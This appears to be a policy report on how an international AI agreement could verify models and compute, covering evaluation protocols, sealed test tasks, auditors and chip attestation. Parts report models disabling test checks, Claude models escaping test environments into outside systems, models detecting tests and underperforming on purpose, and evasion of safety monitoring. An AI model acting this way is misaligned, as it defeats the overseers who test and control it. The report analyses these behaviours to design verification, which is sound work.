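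Suppose a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts to break into a certain kind of computer system. A laboratory that allows one attempt per system will report a success rate of about 10 percent. A laboratory that allows ten independent attempts, and counts a system as broken if any attempt succeeds, will report 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If the agreement requires extra safeguards for models that score above 50 percent, the two laboratories will disagree about whether this model needs them.

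### What two laboratories have to share

| Choice | How it can change the score | What the protocol should fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A little extra training can add or remove an ability | A digital fingerprint of the weights |
| Access | Safeguards can make a model refuse questions it could answer | Whether safeguards are on, and whether testers may retrain the model |
| Tools | A model with a web browser can look up answers | The exact software, and any internet access |
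| Time and tokens | More attempts and longer reasoning usually raise the score | Attempts per task, and limits on time and tokens |
| Prompting effort | Clumsy instructions can hide an ability | A minimum amount of work on the instructions |
| Task set | One laboratory's tasks may be easier | The same tasks, or sets of equal difficulty |
| Scoring | Graders differ, whether they are people or AI models | A marking scheme, and checks on the graders |
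| Uncertainty | A small test gives erratic results | The number of tasks, and how to calculate the margin of error |

The fullest international guidance on these choices is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI institutes. The guidance separates how the model produces its answers from how the laboratory marks them. The laboratory should mark every model's answers the same way, but it may give models different instructions, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is.

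For an AI agreement, the important question is usually what a model could do for somebody who tries hard. So the protocol should let each laboratory write its own instructions but require a minimum amount of effort, perhaps measured in hours of expert work. A laboratory that does less, such as a single afternoon's work, should have to report that.

Laboratories that experiment with instructions can fool themselves, by keeping whichever version happens to do best on the final questions. NAAIMES recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups. Testers use two to five tasks to explore, typically 70 to 80 percent to refine the instructions, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. (These are rules of thumb, and a very large collection of tasks would not need such a big share for refinement.)

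A model may answer the same question differently even when the settings are identical. This can happen even if testers turn off the randomness in how it picks words by setting its "temperature" to zero, because the answers may also depend on how the provider groups requests together. Providers can also run the same model at lower numerical precision to save money, which can make it less capable. Under the guidance, laboratories should therefore record the provider, the settings, the full logs, and the model and test versions.

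The tools a model can use during a test need particular care, because models have found solution files left in the test environment and disabled the checks they were supposed to pass. Internet access can also let a test harm outsiders. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. If a verifier caused a similar incident from inside a foreign data centre, it would be a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one.

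### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an American laboratory gives a model 200 independent tasks and the model completes 62 percent of them. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 6.7 percentage points,

so the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind is probably between 55 and 69 percent.

A Chinese laboratory then tests the same model on 200 other tasks of the same kind and gets 57 percent. The gap is 5 points, but each score has its own margin of error, and the margin for the difference is about 9.5 points. Two laboratories with identical procedures would differ by 5 points or more roughly 30 percent of the time. The gap is therefore very weak evidence that either laboratory did anything differently.

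To detect a real 5-point difference reliably, each laboratory would need about 1,500 tasks:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.05² ≈ 1,500.

Here 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A 95 percent chance of detecting it would take about 2,500 tasks each.

The laboratories can do better by using the same tasks and comparing results task by task. With 200 shared tasks, the model would succeed on 124 in the American laboratory and 114 in the Chinese one. Suppose the laboratories disagree on only 14 tasks, with the model completing 12 only in the American laboratory and 2 only in the Chinese one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 80 tries, so the laboratories should look for a difference in procedure. If they disagree on 60 tasks, split 35 to 25, chance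 alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The scores are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to make laboratories exchange results for each task and not just percentages.

The formulas assume the tasks are independent, but tasks are often related. A set of 200 might consist of 40 basic problems in five versions each, and a model that can do one version can usually do the others. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the 200 tasks carry about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the margin grows from 6.7 points to almost 12. Repeating every task ten times would reduce the random variation in the model's answers, but it wouldn't add new problems.

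Dividing up the tasks makes the shortage worse. If a laboratory has 200 tasks and reserves a quarter of them for the final score, only 50 count toward it, and the margin of error on a score of 62 percent is over 13 points. AI 800-3, published by the US institute NIST, describes statistical methods that can often estimate the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do, and illustrates them with results for 22 models on three common tests. These methods help, but they don't make up for having 50 tasks instead of 1,500.

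When two laboratories' scores for a model differ by more than chance can explain, the protocol should have the lower-scoring laboratory repeat the other's successes and, if they hold up, accept the higher score. Averaging the scores would usually be a mistake, because if one laboratory gets a model to complete a dangerous task without cheating, the model can do it, even if other laboratories failed. Averaging would also tempt governments to help their own developers by putting little effort into their tests.

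### What the existing documents specify

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ITU-T F.748.44 | Approved March 2025 | Benchmarks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products |
| ITU-T F.748.77 | Approved December 2025 | A general framework for assessing foundation models |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | Applying existing software-testing standards to AI |
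| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Final draft in 2026 | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | In development | Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | In development | Judging the quality of systems that generate text |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, open for comment until March 2026 | Automated benchmark tests of language models |
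| NAAIMES guidance | Published July 2026 | The same, for outside evaluators |

ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) is the standard closest in name to what a verifier needs. It has sections on understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, and on automated and manual evaluation, but none of its section headings mentions dangerous abilities, access or safeguards. The companion framework, F.748.77, adds security, interactivity and other criteria. According to its official summary, the 2025 standard should help companies improve their models and help users choose between products. It went from provisional consent to final approval in 51 days, so ITU can be quick when no government objects.

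The ISO/IEC series is broader. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) uses a system's risks to choose suitable tests. That suits a company testing its own product, but two countries that want comparable results need someone to choose the tests for them. Part 7, ISO/IEC's *Red teaming*, is meant to apply to any technology, so its users will probably have to set most of the numbers themselves. Part 8 could be more useful. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, is contributing to it and hopes to settle what makes a benchmark useful and how to keep it relevant as models improve. Parts 2 and 3 already cite the consortium's benchmarks as examples.

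NIST's work is the most practical of the American efforts, and the NAAIMES guidance builds on it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST published a draft TEVV-Athlon Framework in August 2026 that gives organizations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments instead of using a common one. That suits a hospital or a bank but not verification, because two laboratories that each design a good assessment still won't have comparable results.

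NAAIMES comes closest to covering the choices in the first table, but it deliberately left out much of the testing a treaty would involve. Its guidance excludes red teaming, studies of how much a model helps a person with a task such as making a weapon, and *propensity* tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It also doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, or testing agents, although much of its advice applies to agents.

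All these documents also more or less assume that the developer wants a high score, but under an agreement that restricts capable models, the developer would want a low one. A verification protocol therefore needs to account for a developer who trains a model to fail certain tasks, supplies a weakened copy, or discourages the model from trying. Most ordinary benchmark guidance has little reason to cover these cases.

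### Three joint tests without China

Government institutes have already tried testing the same models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined all three joint exercises the network has published, and found none after July 2025.

| Exercise | Who led or published it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Pilot |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Safety in several languages, and cybersecurity |
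| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, United Kingdom for cybersecurity | AI agents |

The February exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A joint Japanese and British test on a similar subject exposed a disagreement that better measurement wouldn't resolve. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* cites the test as an example of how countries' different risk thresholds can affect joint testing. Two laboratories can agree on what a model did but disagree about whether it was acceptable. A protocol can reduce this problem by having laboratories report what happened and leave the judgement to the parties, as the OPCW's laboratories do with chemicals.

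*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the July exercise. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two other models as judges. People also marked the results afterward. The organizers were more interested in problems with the method than in the models' scores, which was wise at such an early stage. The human markers could see the AI judges' verdicts for reference, and this could have made the judges look more accurate than they were, because people who see a verdict first tend to agree with it. A treaty protocol should have people mark a sample without seeing any other grade.

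The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but it is still a member of the network, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. China is not a member, so the ten members can agree on a procedure without finding out whether it would hold up in a dispute between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

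The network also wouldn't be a neutral host. After it met in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026) announced that its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. China's institutions are more active at ITU. If this continues, the United States could help develop one set of testing methods and China another. ITU already reports that laboratories' safety protocols "are rarely interoperable" and that standards bodies' vocabularies only partly overlap.

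SC 42 is a reasonable place to bring the two together, because both countries already take part in it. It could use the network's July guidance as a starting text, with an American and a Chinese editor. A joint test could come first and would need no treaty. The two laboratories could separately test an openly available model on the same 200 harmless tasks, then compare their answers task by task. They would probably learn more from examining where they disagreed than from a year of commenting on drafts.

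### Public procedures and sealed tasks

Published questions and answers can end up in a model's training data even if nobody means to cheat, and the model will then look more capable than it is. Under a treaty, a dishonest developer might instead train the model to fail the questions so that it looks less capable. Some questions are also dangerous to publish, since a detailed exam on making a nerve agent could help someone learn to make one.

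The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says evaluators can withhold dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber material and ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The Canadian institute in the network argues for being as open as possible about everything else. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should share enough for others to understand and trust the results.

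NIST's AITE evaluation programme, which started in July 2026, is a working example of a public procedure with hidden tasks. It uses common measures and scoring, but developers can't see the data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first tests cover models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. These subjects are much less sensitive than weapons, and the developers trust NIST, or at least don't regard it as a foreign power.

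If a treaty secretariat kept the test tasks for an AI agreement, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file before each test. Anyone later allowed to open the file could then confirm that nobody had swapped the tasks after the model had answered. The secretariat could also publish harmless tasks after retiring them, so that outsiders could find mistakes.

Using the sealed tasks is harder than storing them. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record every task. If the developer sends the model to a laboratory, the laboratory gets a copy of the weights, which are worth far more than the tasks. The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues describe could protect both the tasks and the weights, but somebody would have to build it first. Until then, the secretariat should assume that it can use each task only once on a developer's own computers.

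Writing 1,500 good tasks takes a lot of expert time, and a developer might have several models to test in a year. The secretariat could start with a few hundred tasks for each model and save its larger collection for models whose scores fall near the limit. A few hundred tasks are enough to show that a model scoring 15 percent is below a limit of 50 percent.

The United States and China would also be reluctant to show each other their best questions about biological weapons. Each could write its own sealed half of the test, and they could compare the difficulty of the halves by trying both on openly available models. Suppose three such models score 30, 50 and 70 percent on the American half, and 32, 49 and 71 on the Chinese half. The halves are about equally hard, at least for those models. If a new Chinese model scores 65 percent on one half and 40 on the other, somebody may have leaked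 questions from the half with the higher score, or the halves may test different skills. Either way, the verifier has a reason to investigate before announcing a result.

### When the model recognizes the test

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. NAAIMES warns that this can happen when something in the model's instructions suggests a test, such as an obviously invented company or a problem that is too tidy. Some models write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested. A model that doesn't write this may still have noticed, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure such unstated awareness.

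Test detection affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that behaves well when it detects a test will look safe in every laboratory, however many tasks it is given. To skew a test of ability, the model has to do badly on purpose, which is less natural but would suit a developer who wanted to stay under a limit.

A protocol can make such behaviour easier to find. Laboratories could report how often a model mentioned being tested and prepare two versions of some tasks, one obviously artificial and one as close as possible to ordinary use. If a model completed 62 percent of 200 artificial tasks and 75 percent of 200 realistic ones of equal difficulty, luck would be an unlikely explanation. Testers could also ask to train the model briefly on similar tasks, because a model that is holding back will often improve unusually fast. Developers may refuse, because this requires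 much deeper access than asking the model questions.

None of these checks would prove that a model has no hidden ability. Negotiators should therefore treat a high score on a dangerous task as much stronger evidence than a low one, and should avoid agreements that permanently exempt a model from the rules after one low score.

### The tested model and the one in use

Even a good test is of little use if it is run on the wrong model. To confirm which model it is testing, the verifier can compare fingerprints of the weights. Chips might one day prove which weights they are running, a method that belongs in the hardware specification. NAAIMES suggests comparing a few results with the scores the developer has reported, which is a simpler way to detect a faulty copy. This works well for accidental faults, but it would miss a deliberately weak copy, because the developer would report weak scores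 to match.

Matching weights aren't enough either, because customers use a whole system that also includes tools, instructions and safeguards. According to an earlier summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the network's members agreed that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but had not agreed on how. A model that fails to break into a computer network on its own might succeed after a customer connects it to better software.

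The protocol also needs to set how long a test result stays valid. ITU points out that developers now update models weekly, so yearly certificates soon go out of date. Requiring a new test after every change would overwhelm the laboratories, but requiring one only after a large amount of extra training would miss many improvements, because even a tiny amount can noticeably improve a model, as it did with Llama 3.1 405B. A workable rule might combine a short automatic test after each update with a full test every few months and an immediate full test when a developer adds a powerful new tool.

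### Triggers based on ability

So far the example rule has used computing power to decide which models need testing. The leading American companies are now arguing about what could replace or supplement computing power. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to act as an assistant. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the proposal to use it for "shared safety standards". Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would wait at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

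A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one-half has a perplexity of 2. If the probability is always one-quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and lower is better for both. A standards committee would find a perplexity test much easier to specify than a test of hacking, because the laboratory needs no prompts, judges or tools. The test would need a common set of text that no developer had trained on, and a common unit, since companies divide words into tokens differently.

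Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining that loss alone would make a poor limit because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

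| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

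In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still think that a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other proposals. They also found that a developer could cheat by building a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text very badly, and so stay within the limit, but would be just as useful apart from its spelling. Pachocki had also acknowledged several problems, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the advances made after the first stage of training.

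Faisal reports that Kaplan proposed three measures in place of a single limit: a score for the finished model's abilities, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A standards body could help with each to a different extent. The ability score is the easiest to write down, though the committee would have to keep replacing tests that had become too easy. Evasion tests need sealed tasks and depend on which monitoring system the model is trying to evade.

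Research speed-up is the furthest from being a measurement in the standards sense. METR, a non-profit evaluator with unusually good access to Anthropic, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were that uncertain while looking at the same data, American and Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to do better. For now, an estimate of the speed-up could justify a closer look at a company, but it shouldn't decide whether a country has broken a treaty.

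An agreement could require a full test when any one of the triggers is crossed, such as a run above 10^26 FLOP or a model score above 150 on an agreed index. A developer would then have to fake more than one kind of result to avoid the test. However, an error in either measurement could trigger a test for a cautious developer that had stayed below both thresholds, so the index, like the FLOP count, would need a published margin of error.

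### Who checks the assessors

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to let outsiders check them. Mascellino describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

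The companies have since agreed to hire the external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). So an auditor could spend the first month without the standards it is supposed to apply. Nothing specifies when the auditors must finish.

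Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or give an honest firm such a narrow job that it never examines the main danger. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of the assessors' work. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would presumably benefit from such requirements, but the omission is real and readers can confirm it for themselves.

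METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what a capable outsider can do under present arrangements. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published account, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made the cuts, and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss. This is much better than a secret report, but a Chinese reader would have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that only METR and Anthropic had seen. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, which would help if they reached their conclusions separately.

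A treaty would need stricter rules than the accord. The verification agency, not the developer, should choose the laboratory, pay it from a common fund and decide what it examines. Laboratories should have to publish their commercial ties, and the agency should be able to read the uncensored report even if the public can't. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 wouldn't show whether a laboratory is good at eliciting a model's capabilities.

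The agency could find out with an AI version of the OPCW's proficiency tests. An organizer would take several copies of an openly available model, train some of them to hide a harmless ability, such as solving a particular kind of puzzle, and send all the copies to the laboratories. A good laboratory would find the ability in the copies trained to hide it and not report it in the others. American and Chinese laboratories could take the same test at the same time, and a government that doubted the other side's assessors could look at their grades.

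## Writing a specification for proof from the hardware

Counting FLOP and testing models both depend on records that a developer could falsify. Cheating would be harder if the chips produced some of those records and signed them with keys that the developer can't read. *Hardware attestation* is a signed report from a device about its identity, software or state, which another party can check. Cloud companies already offer it to customers who want to know what is running on a rented machine, and engineers have standardized most of the steps. But those customers usually trust the company that made the chip, and a Chinese inspector in an American data centre probably wouldn't.

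### How a chip answers a challenge

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a chip in a foreign data centre is running approved system software that keeps an accurate log of the chip's work.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip signs with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.
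2. Whenever the chip starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, and adds the fingerprint to a protected record.
3. The verifier sends a *challenge*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the record and the challenge together and sends them back.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the record with the *reference values*, the fingerprints of approved software.

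The challenge stops the developer from saving an honest reply on Monday and sending it again for the rest of the month. The protected record stops a forbidden program from covering its tracks, because software can add to the record but can't rewrite it. Each addition works like this:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program).

A hash is a calculation that turns any input into a short number and is impractical to reverse. If a forbidden program loads, its hash changes every later value, and no program that loads afterwards can undo the change.

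A correct reply shows that the chip loaded approved software. The software could still have a fault, and somebody could have exploited it since the chip started.

### What the existing standards cover

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, gave the IETF a common vocabulary for these steps. People from Microsoft, Intel and Huawei helped write it, which is encouraging given the American restrictions on Huawei at the time. It doesn't assume a particular type of processor or prescribe what a report must contain, so it could apply to both American and Chinese chips. But it is only informational, so a treaty would need to cite something stricter.

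Negotiators should be careful with the vocabulary of RFC 9334, in which the "verifier" is whoever checks the chip's report and the "relying party" is whoever acts on the result. A cloud customer can leave the checking to a service that the chip's manufacturer runs. If negotiators copied these terms unchanged into an AI agreement, an American chipmaker could end up as the "verifier" of American data centres.

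RFC 9334 also omits much of the detail on reference values, which were outside the working group's charter when it wrote the document. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a later document that covers them in more detail. The omission is a large gap for an AI agreement. Suppose Nvidia fixes a security fault in its chips' software, and the verification agency needs 60 days to examine the new version. The data centre must either run software with a known fault for two months or install the fix and fail every check until the agency approves it. A specification should set a deadline for the examination and state what the data centre may run in the meantime.

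The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip in most business laptops, stores keys and the protected record. Its international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, describes what the module does but not how well it must resist attack. According to the summary of ISO/IEC (2015), defining "a specific strength of function or assurance level" is out of scope. Two modules could therefore both meet the standard even if a skilled thief could extract the key from one in an afternoon but needed a year for the other. An AI agreement would need a separate requirement for resistance to attacks by states, and laboratories that can test for it.

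Other groups have standardized smaller pieces. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the Trusted Computing Group, derives a new key from a chip's secret and the fingerprint of its first program, so altered software gets a different key. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry group DMTF, specifies how one component requests certificates and a signed report from another, and Nvidia's H100 uses it. OpenTitan and Caliptra are designs for a *root of trust*, the small circuit that starts first and that all later checks rely on. Both designs are public, so engineers in Beijing can read them too.

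| Part of the job | Existing work | What an AI agreement would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and vocabulary | RFC 9334 | Who checks the reports, and who approves software |
| Keys and the software record | TPM (ISO/IEC 11889) | How well the module must resist a state |
| Keys that change with the software | DICE | Who puts the original secret in the chip |
| Requests and signed replies | SPDM | What the reply must reveal about AI work |
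| Open circuit designs | OpenTitan, Caliptra | Whether a particular chip matches the design |

### Proving what the chip worked on

Ordinary attestation identifies a chip's system software. To check the 10^26 rule, the verifier also needs to know how much arithmetic the chip did, for which training run, and which weights the run produced. Approved software could keep a running count of the operations and sign it every minute or so, along with fingerprints of the training code and the weights.

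The hard part is connecting the count to the right job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Even if the verifier trusts the system software, it has to establish what code is running and where the model and data are in memory, when the developer may be trying to disguise them. For example, a training job could be part of a large program that mostly answers customers' questions.

Proving that a developer uses the same model that the laboratory tested is somewhat easier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running the model in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The environment could be limited to code that both sides had approved, and the verifier could check that the fingerprints of the code and weights in everyday use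 match those from the test. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state.

A specification also needs a rule for missing reports, because chips break and networks lose messages. A cautious rule would count a chip as running at its maximum rate whenever it failed to report. The run of 100,000 chips for 30 days at 35 percent utilization comes to 0.91 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer could lose about 5.5 percent of the reports before this rule pushed the total over 10^26. Developers would gain nothing by unplugging the reporting equipment and would have a good reason to repair it when it broke.

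### Proving where the chip is

A verifier can't simply ask a chip for its location, because the owner could feed it false satellite signals. The time a reply takes is harder to fake. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2.

If a trusted server sends a challenge and gets the signed reply 1 millisecond later, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, since cables don't run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by holding back the reply, but can't make it seem closer. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is near a permitted place, but a slow reply is little evidence of where the chip is.

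The time the chip takes to sign complicates this. Suppose signing takes 5 milliseconds, and the verifier subtracts that from the measured time. A developer who secretly cuts the signing time to 3 milliseconds could then move the chip 200 kilometres farther away without changing the result. A better procedure has the chip commit to a secret in advance, return a few bits of it immediately and sign afterwards, so that the verifier times only the quick exchange. The verifier should also allow for links through air, where signals travel about 50 percent faster than in ordinary fibre. Against a state that would build such a link, a 1-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 150 kilometres.

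A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres has about the same area as Belgium. One centred on Singapore also includes the Malaysian state of Johor, where companies have built many data centres. A verifier would need timing accurate to a small fraction of a millisecond, and probably several servers, to tell the two sides of the border apart.

Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists this technique among methods the United States could introduce in about a year at relatively low cost, because it builds on attestation features that chips already have. It reveals little about a chip during shipping or storage, before anyone has switched it on. Avellar suggests using delays as a first check and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. An owner could, however, stage the video or generate it with AI. The proposal is for enforcing export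 controls, but Avellar says the experience could also help with future AI agreements.

The technique also depends heavily on keeping the chip's key secret. Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A small device next to the trusted server could then answer every challenge while the real chip worked elsewhere. The server needs protection too, because moving it would move the circle.

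The US Congress may require something similar before any AI agreement exists. The Chip Security Act would make exporters equip advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting smuggling. In November 2026, negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would choose among about four options, only one of which is location signals. Another is "periodic" inspections, which Rehman criticizes because owners who can predict a visit can move chips beforehand.

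The industry has given mixed signals about whether chips can report their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying in private that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this and never put it in writing. Since December 2025, it has offered customers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a chip is in.

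China is unlikely to see an American location check as neutral. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A location check would be easier for China to accept if the agreement specified who receives the result and applied the check to both sides' chips.

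### Who vouches for the chip

A certificate from the manufacturer is useful only to people who trust the manufacturer. The risk depends on whose side the manufacturer is on.

| The chipmaker is close to | What it could secretly do | Who should worry |
|---|---|---|
| The prover's government | Certify a key that a computer program uses to invent reports | The verifier |
| The verifier's government | Add a function that leaks secrets or shuts the chip down | The prover |
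| A third country | Either, under pressure or for money | Both, though perhaps less |

The first row covers American data centres full of American chips. If the US government ordered Nvidia to certify 10,000 false keys, one ordinary server could sign reports for 10,000 supposedly idle chips, and China would see valid signatures. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in China.

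One proposed safeguard is for engineers from both countries to watch the manufacturer create the keys. They would also need to check the silicon, since a changed circuit could reveal a key or ignore part of the approved software. According to Baker and colleagues, scanning a finished chip to confirm that its layout matches the published design is an open problem. The scan would have to find a change to a few circuits among billions, and it would probably destroy the chip, so inspectors could examine only a sample. Open designs such as Caliptra help by giving inspectors a design to compare the chip with.

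An owner with physical access to a chip can also defeat some current protections.

### Devices outside the chip

If neither side trusts the other's chips, each can put its own instruments around them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by a researcher seeking corrections, treats any processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made and assembled it in its own country.

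In this design, the network taps hash the data passing between the AI chips, sign the hashes and send only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some intervals at random, and the developer has to load the original data for them into a sealed computer room. Software there checks the data against the declared work and releases an answer in an agreed format. If the developer has altered the data, it won't match the signed hashes.

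Random checks are efficient because a cheater has to avoid being caught every time. If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

Both sides can attach their own minimal processors to the same tap and compare the hashes, so a hidden flaw in one side's device would show up as a mismatch. The components that both sides have to trust are simple, and inspectors can examine them. The site would still need cameras, sensors or guards to stop anyone from bypassing the taps. The draft's target is a cost below 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

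False alarms could be a bigger political problem than the cost. According to the draft, such a system would probably screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest workload in a million failed because of a faulty cable or a software bug, a system screening two million a day would raise two false alarms daily, or more than 700 a year. No government could treat each one as a treaty violation. But if the parties got used to ignoring them, a cheater could pass off a real violation as a malfunction. A standards committee could help by specifying how to measure the error rate before installation and what to try before anyone makes an accusation.

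Analog sensors help mainly with adding up a site's computing use. They reveal less about the work than taps do but are less likely to capture secrets. Baker and colleagues judge that features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but that external devices are probably the best way to monitor existing chips.

| Technology | In use now | Still research |
|---|---|---|
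| Chip features | Checks on start-up software, signed reports, trusted execution environments | Identifying an AI job that somebody is trying to disguise, and resisting states |
| Location checks | Monitoring tools that could indicate a chip's country | A network of guarded servers that both sides trust |
| Network taps | General-purpose taps for copying traffic | Taps that both sides trust, and software to match the data with declared AI work |
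| Analog sensors | Ordinary power meters | Predicting a job's power use, and detecting code that fools the re-runs |

A simpler device might avoid much of this work. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection would be enough to answer customers' questions but would make large training runs across many groups inefficient. At 35 percent utilization, 128 H100s would need about 70 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The verifier would inspect cables instead of reading code, which both governments might prefer. The limit would become less effective if researchers learned to train models with much less communication, so the specification should state the permitted data rate as a number that the parties can lower.

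### Ciphers from China and the United States

Governments have also distrusted the cryptographic algorithms in security chips. China developed the trusted cryptography module as an alternative to the TPM. It does roughly the same jobs, such as checking a computer's software and proving the computer's identity. The State Cryptography Administration (2012) specified that it should use the Chinese algorithms SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption.

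The 2009 edition of the international standard specified cryptographic algorithms and key sizes (ISO/IEC, 2009). TPM 2.0, which became the 2015 edition, lets manufacturers choose from a longer list that includes the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4. China voted for it in the final ballot, according to the Trusted Computing Group (2015). The wider choice may have helped. After the long dispute over WAPI, it was a fairly small concession to make for China's support of an international security standard.

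An AI agreement could follow this example by fixing the format of a report and letting each country choose its own algorithm. But an inspector would have to trust an algorithm that the other side chose, unlike a laptop owner, who chooses one for their own protection. It would be safer to require two signatures on every report, one using each country's recommended algorithm, and to reject the report if either signature fails.

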